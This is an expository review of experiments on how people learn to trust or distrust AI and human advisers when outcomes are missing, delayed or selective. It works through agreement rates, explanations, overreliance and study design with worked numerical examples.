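Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people can tell good advisers from bad ones without seeing outcomes. Their 46 participants judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, said how sure they were, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong,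 while the rest got no feedback on individual trials.

Participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent, and the size of this difference did not detectably depend on feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn how accurate an adviser is without being told the answers. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the difference in ratings was not quite statistically significant among the 23 people without feedback (p = .07). A moderate benefit of feedback could also easily go undetected in a study this small.

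Agreement makes such learning possible. On a question with two options, a user and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the user's accuracy, b is the adviser's, and their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Participants heard each adviser 100 times, but a statistician would need about 600 cases with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from agreement alone, compared with about 80 if the outcomes were visible.

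People can judge advice better by giving most weight to agreement on cases they feel sure about. On questions where the same user is right 90% of the time, the agreement rates are 74% and 58%. On questions where the user is guessing, both rates are 50%, so agreement carries no information about the advice's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do weight agreement by their own confidence.

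In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback followed good and bad advisers alike, partly because both kinds agreed with the students equally often. The students therefore couldn't use agreement to tell them apart. In ordinary use, a consistently wrong adviser would contradict a competent user much more often than a good adviser would.

### An AI that shares the user's mistakes

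The formula fails when the user and the AI tend to make the same errors. Suppose a user judges 100 cases with two possible answers and gets 70 right. AI A is right on 80 cases, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. AI B is right on 65 and makes all of the user's mistakes.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 70 cases the user gets right | 56 | 65 |
| Right, of the 30 cases the user gets wrong | 24 | 0 |
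| Accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Agreement with the user | 62% | 95% |

B looks far better than A when the user judges them by agreement, although B is less accurate than the user working alone. B is wrong every time it disagrees with the user, so it can't correct any of the user's mistakes. A could correct 24 of them, but to the user these corrections look like errors by the AI.

People do seem to judge AI systems this way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to make 30 speed-dating predictions, the kind of task that Ahn and colleagues also used. For each of the first 20 couples, at least 80% of people in a pilot study had made the same prediction, usually with high confidence. Some of these popular predictions were wrong. The model matched the popular prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of these couples, and participants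 never learned any outcomes. Participants relied on the model more for the last ten couples when it had matched the popular prediction more often on the first 20.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 couples how accurate the model had been overall, either 50% or 80%. From then on, reliance depended mostly on this figure, and earlier agreement with the model no longer made a clear difference. An overall accuracy figure could therefore stop the user in the example from preferring B. It would not show which of A's recommendations to doubt, so it should mainly affect the level of reliance.

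Neither study included explanations of the AI's advice. Explanations might strengthen the preference for a like-minded AI, because users could agree with its reasons as well as its advice. For example, someone who wrongly believes that shared hobbies decide whether a couple will meet again could find an AI more convincing because it cites hobbies. Testing this would require an AI that shares the user's errors and a comparison group that sees its advice without explanations.

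### Errors that users can recognize

Users can also test an AI on questions whose answers they already know. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people saw an AI label pictures of either shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a rectangle or a dog, and others were obscure or invented. Participants got no feedback, but they judged the familiar shapes correctly 99.7% of the time. When the AI had just labeled a familiar shape correctly, the odds that participants would accept its label for the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high as when it had just made a mistake.

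Users here learn from outcomes they supply themselves, which works only if the AI's accuracy on easy cases indicates its accuracy on hard ones. It roughly did in this experiment, because the researchers raised and lowered both together. But an AI that never confuses a dog with a cat may still be poor at naming rare birds, and a user who tests it on dogs would then rely on it too much for birds.

The experiment also shows that people readily accept a claim about an AI when they can check only part of its work. The AI was wrong on eight of ten pictures in one stretch, then became accurate again for everyone. Before it did, some participants read a message saying that its underlying model had been updated. They ended up trusting the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than people who read no message, even though its later performance was the same for both groups.

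### Explained advice without outcomes

The experiments described so far tested advice without explanations. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that randomized whether advice came with an explanation. In three of them, a total of 791 students each screened 16 résumés for a management job, some without advice and others with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the résumés. In two of these three experiments, the explanation highlighted the words that supposedly influenced the AI's advice most. In the third, colored bars showed how well the applicant met each criterion. Participants got detailed feedback on two practice résumés, but the paper describes none for the 16 that followed.

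When the AI was wrong, participants made the right decision 61 to 63% of the time, compared with 71 to 73% for people without advice. They could only call an applicant suitable or unsuitable, so every wrong decision in these cases matched the AI's recommendation. This means they accepted nearly four in ten wrong recommendations, and their error rate was about ten percentage points higher than it would have been without advice.

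Explanations did not detectably change overreliance in any of the three experiments. Estimated overreliance was slightly lower with explanations in two experiments and higher in the third. Pooling the published odds ratios gives a range from about 6 points less overreliance to 3 points more. An increase as large as the 32 points that Jones and colleagues found for conversations with an unhelpful adviser, without feedback, is therefore very unlikely here. The explanations in these experiments were highlighted words and bars that contained no persuasive argument, which may account for much of the difference.

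When the advice was wrong, people who saw the bars were more confident in their decisions than people who saw the advice alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This happened even though the bars could have exposed some errors, for example when every criterion was green but the AI still rejected the applicant. When the advice was right, the bars made no clear difference to confidence. If people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure, the extra confidence could lead them to treat its errors as evidence that it is reliable.

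When people accepted wrong advice, they also rated its quality about as highly as that of correct advice they accepted. Without outcomes, an error the user misses looks like another success. The user then counts as AI errors only the ones they caught, plus some correct advice they wrongly rejected. Cecil and colleagues did not analyze how reliance changed from the first résumé to the last, so their results can't show whether this miscounting made people more trusting over time.

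Users could catch more errors if working with explained advice taught them about the subject. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three different questions on each fact, and the researchers compared their first and third answers. On the second question, each participant got help from an AI but no feedback for some facts, and for others got no help but was told whether the answer was right.

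The table gives the average learning score, roughly the share of the possible improvement that people achieved.

| What the AI provided | Learning with the AI | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the user's own first answer | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

When people saw a recommendation with its explanation, they made better choices at the time but learned no more than when they were only told whether they had been right. They learned much more when the AI gave only the explanation and they had to work out the answer from it. A replication confirmed this result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who are given the answer can skip the thinking that would help them remember the fact.

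People also learned well, scoring between 0.32 and 0.35, when they answered without an AI and then saw the explanation and whether they had been right. Seeing the outcome may have helped, but it wasn't essential, because people learned about as much from the AI's explanation alone.

The AI in these experiments was always right, so they measured learning about nutrition and did not directly measure overreliance. But their results suggest that users are less likely to gradually learn to catch an AI's errors just by reading its explained recommendations. Showing the explanation without the recommendation might help, although an attentive reader could also learn a false fact from a misleading explanation.

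### Advice that gets worse partway through

An AI can become less accurate after an update or on cases unlike its training data. Users who don't see outcomes would have to notice the decline themselves. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified 216 images with help from a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The AI was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next 72 before returning to 90%. Participants saw only the AI's label, with no explanation, and the researchers describe feedback only for practice trials with the shapes.

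Participants accepted 86% of the AI's right labels and 45% of its wrong ones. They discriminated well for people who saw no outcomes, because they could judge many of the images themselves. Their performance dropped while the AI was doing badly but returned to its earlier level once the AI recovered, so the bad period had no visible lasting effect on how well they used the advice.

This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to learn. A careful learner who started with the Beta(8,2) belief and, unlike these participants, saw every outcome would estimate the AI's accuracy at about 89% after the first 72 images and about 75% after the bad stretch. Participants working alone had performed at a level equivalent to roughly 68% correct, so this learner would still follow the AI when the two disagreed. Only someone who gave recent errors extra weight would have stopped following the AI during the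 bad stretch, when it was right less than half the time.

It is unclear whether participants trusted the AI less after the decline. The results section and discussion report that trust fell, but the abstract reports that it rose. The published regression estimates, taken at face value, fit the abstract.

Peters and Scharlau also warned half of the participants to stay skeptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warned participants accepted 44% of the wrong labels, compared with 46% for the others, and benefited slightly less from the right ones. The general warning did little to make up for not knowing when the AI had failed.

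### Outcomes that come late

At work, people often do learn the outcome eventually. Lu and Yin give college admissions and long-term investment as examples of decisions whose results take a long time to appear. A delay keeps people following a bad adviser for longer, even if they learn perfectly from each outcome once it arrives.

The learner described earlier needs 30 outcomes to discover that an AI is right only 60% of the time, while their own judgment is right 65% of the time. If they make ten decisions a week and each result arrives after 12 weeks, they get the thirtieth result at the end of week 15, after making 150 decisions. If they follow the AI until then, they will make on average 7.5 more errors than they would have made using their own judgment, compared with 1.5 more if they had seen each result immediately. If the developer updates the AI in the meantime, the late results will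 also apply to an earlier version.

Late outcomes should make it even harder to learn which explanations to believe. An admissions officer who finds out in June that a student has failed would need to recall what the AI said about that student the previous year. If no one saved the explanation, the outcome can still lower the officer's overall trust in the AI, but the officer can't use it to learn what a bad explanation looks like.

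### Outcomes for only one of the choices

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A college learns how its admitted students perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. This is called selective feedback, and it can make an AI look much better or worse than it is.

Suppose 50 of 100 job applicants are suitable, and a recruiter follows every recommendation from one of two AIs. Both AIs are right about 68 applicants, but one recommends few people and the other recommends many.

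| | Strict AI | Lenient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 20 | 80 |
| Suitable people hired | 19 | 49 |
| Suitable people rejected | 31 | 1 |
| Accuracy on all 100 applicants | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy on the people hired | 95% | 61% |

The recruiter sees only how the hired people turn out. With the strict AI, one of the 20 people hired fails, although the AI has also turned away 31 suitable applicants. With the lenient AI, which is equally accurate, 31 of the 80 people hired fail. A recruiter who learned from these outcomes would trust the strict AI far too much and the lenient one somewhat too little.

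Explanations for rejections also go untested. If the strict AI keeps rejecting applicants for gaps in their employment history, the recruiter never sees those applicants succeed in the job and so has no reason to doubt the explanation. More hiring under the same policy would not help. To test the explanation, the recruiter would have to hire some applicants the AI recommended rejecting, or find out how they performed elsewhere.

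Selective feedback leaves the recruiter with a skewed sample of the AI's record no matter how many outcomes they see, whereas someone who waits long enough for delayed outcomes will eventually see a fair sample.

### Errors that show up in the work

In some tasks, users can see an AI's mistakes as soon as they act on its advice. In *Describe or Direct?*, O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues (2026) had 20 medical imaging students repair 20 staff rosters that broke scheduling rules. For each student, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alternated between only describing the problem and also suggesting fixes. A student who tried a bad suggestion could find that the roster still didn't work.

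In group discussions afterwards, students said that invented facts and failed suggestions had lowered their trust. One added that "it didn't change my approach because you have to trust it" for the tool to work. Yet average reported trust rose over the tasks for both kinds of explanation. Students got used to the software during the session, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the rise may have little to do with how well the AI performed. The published statistics also imply that the trend was fitted to nine task averages, although there were 20 tasks.

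Some students' responses to the errors are more informative than the trust scores. One stopped following the exact suggestions and used the explanations only to find the part of the roster that needed attention. Another began skipping the first suggestion in favor of the second or third. The first student had apparently learned to separate the useful part of the explanation from the unreliable part, which a measure of overall reliance would miss. However, these are recollections from a few people, and O'Callahan and colleagues did not measure how often students accepted wrong suggestions.

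Whether a roster works is also only a partial test of the advice. Software can confirm that a roster satisfies the rules but may miss that the new shifts are unfair to someone. Some students hesitated over suggestions for this reason. Users who judged the AI only by whether the roster worked would count an unfair solution as a success.

### From one session to months of use

None of these experiments shows how the effect of explanations changes over weeks of real work. The rostering students worked on simulated problems and had no comparison group without explanations. Peters and Scharlau brought people back on another day, but gave advice only in the second session and never explained it. Gajos and Mamykina tested learning within a single sitting, which took a median of six minutes in their first experiment.

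A field study would need to assign explained and unexplained advice at random and keep the two groups apart for weeks, since colleagues who discussed the advice would make the groups more alike. It would also need to track people who stop using the AI. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, who accept 60% of the AI's wrong advice on average. If the 40 most skeptical people in one group, who accept only 30%, stop using the AI, the average among the remaining 60 rises to 80%, though none of them accepts more wrong advice than before. If explanations affect who stops, comparing only the remaining users could show an explanation effect that grows or shrinks over the months even though no individual has learned anything.
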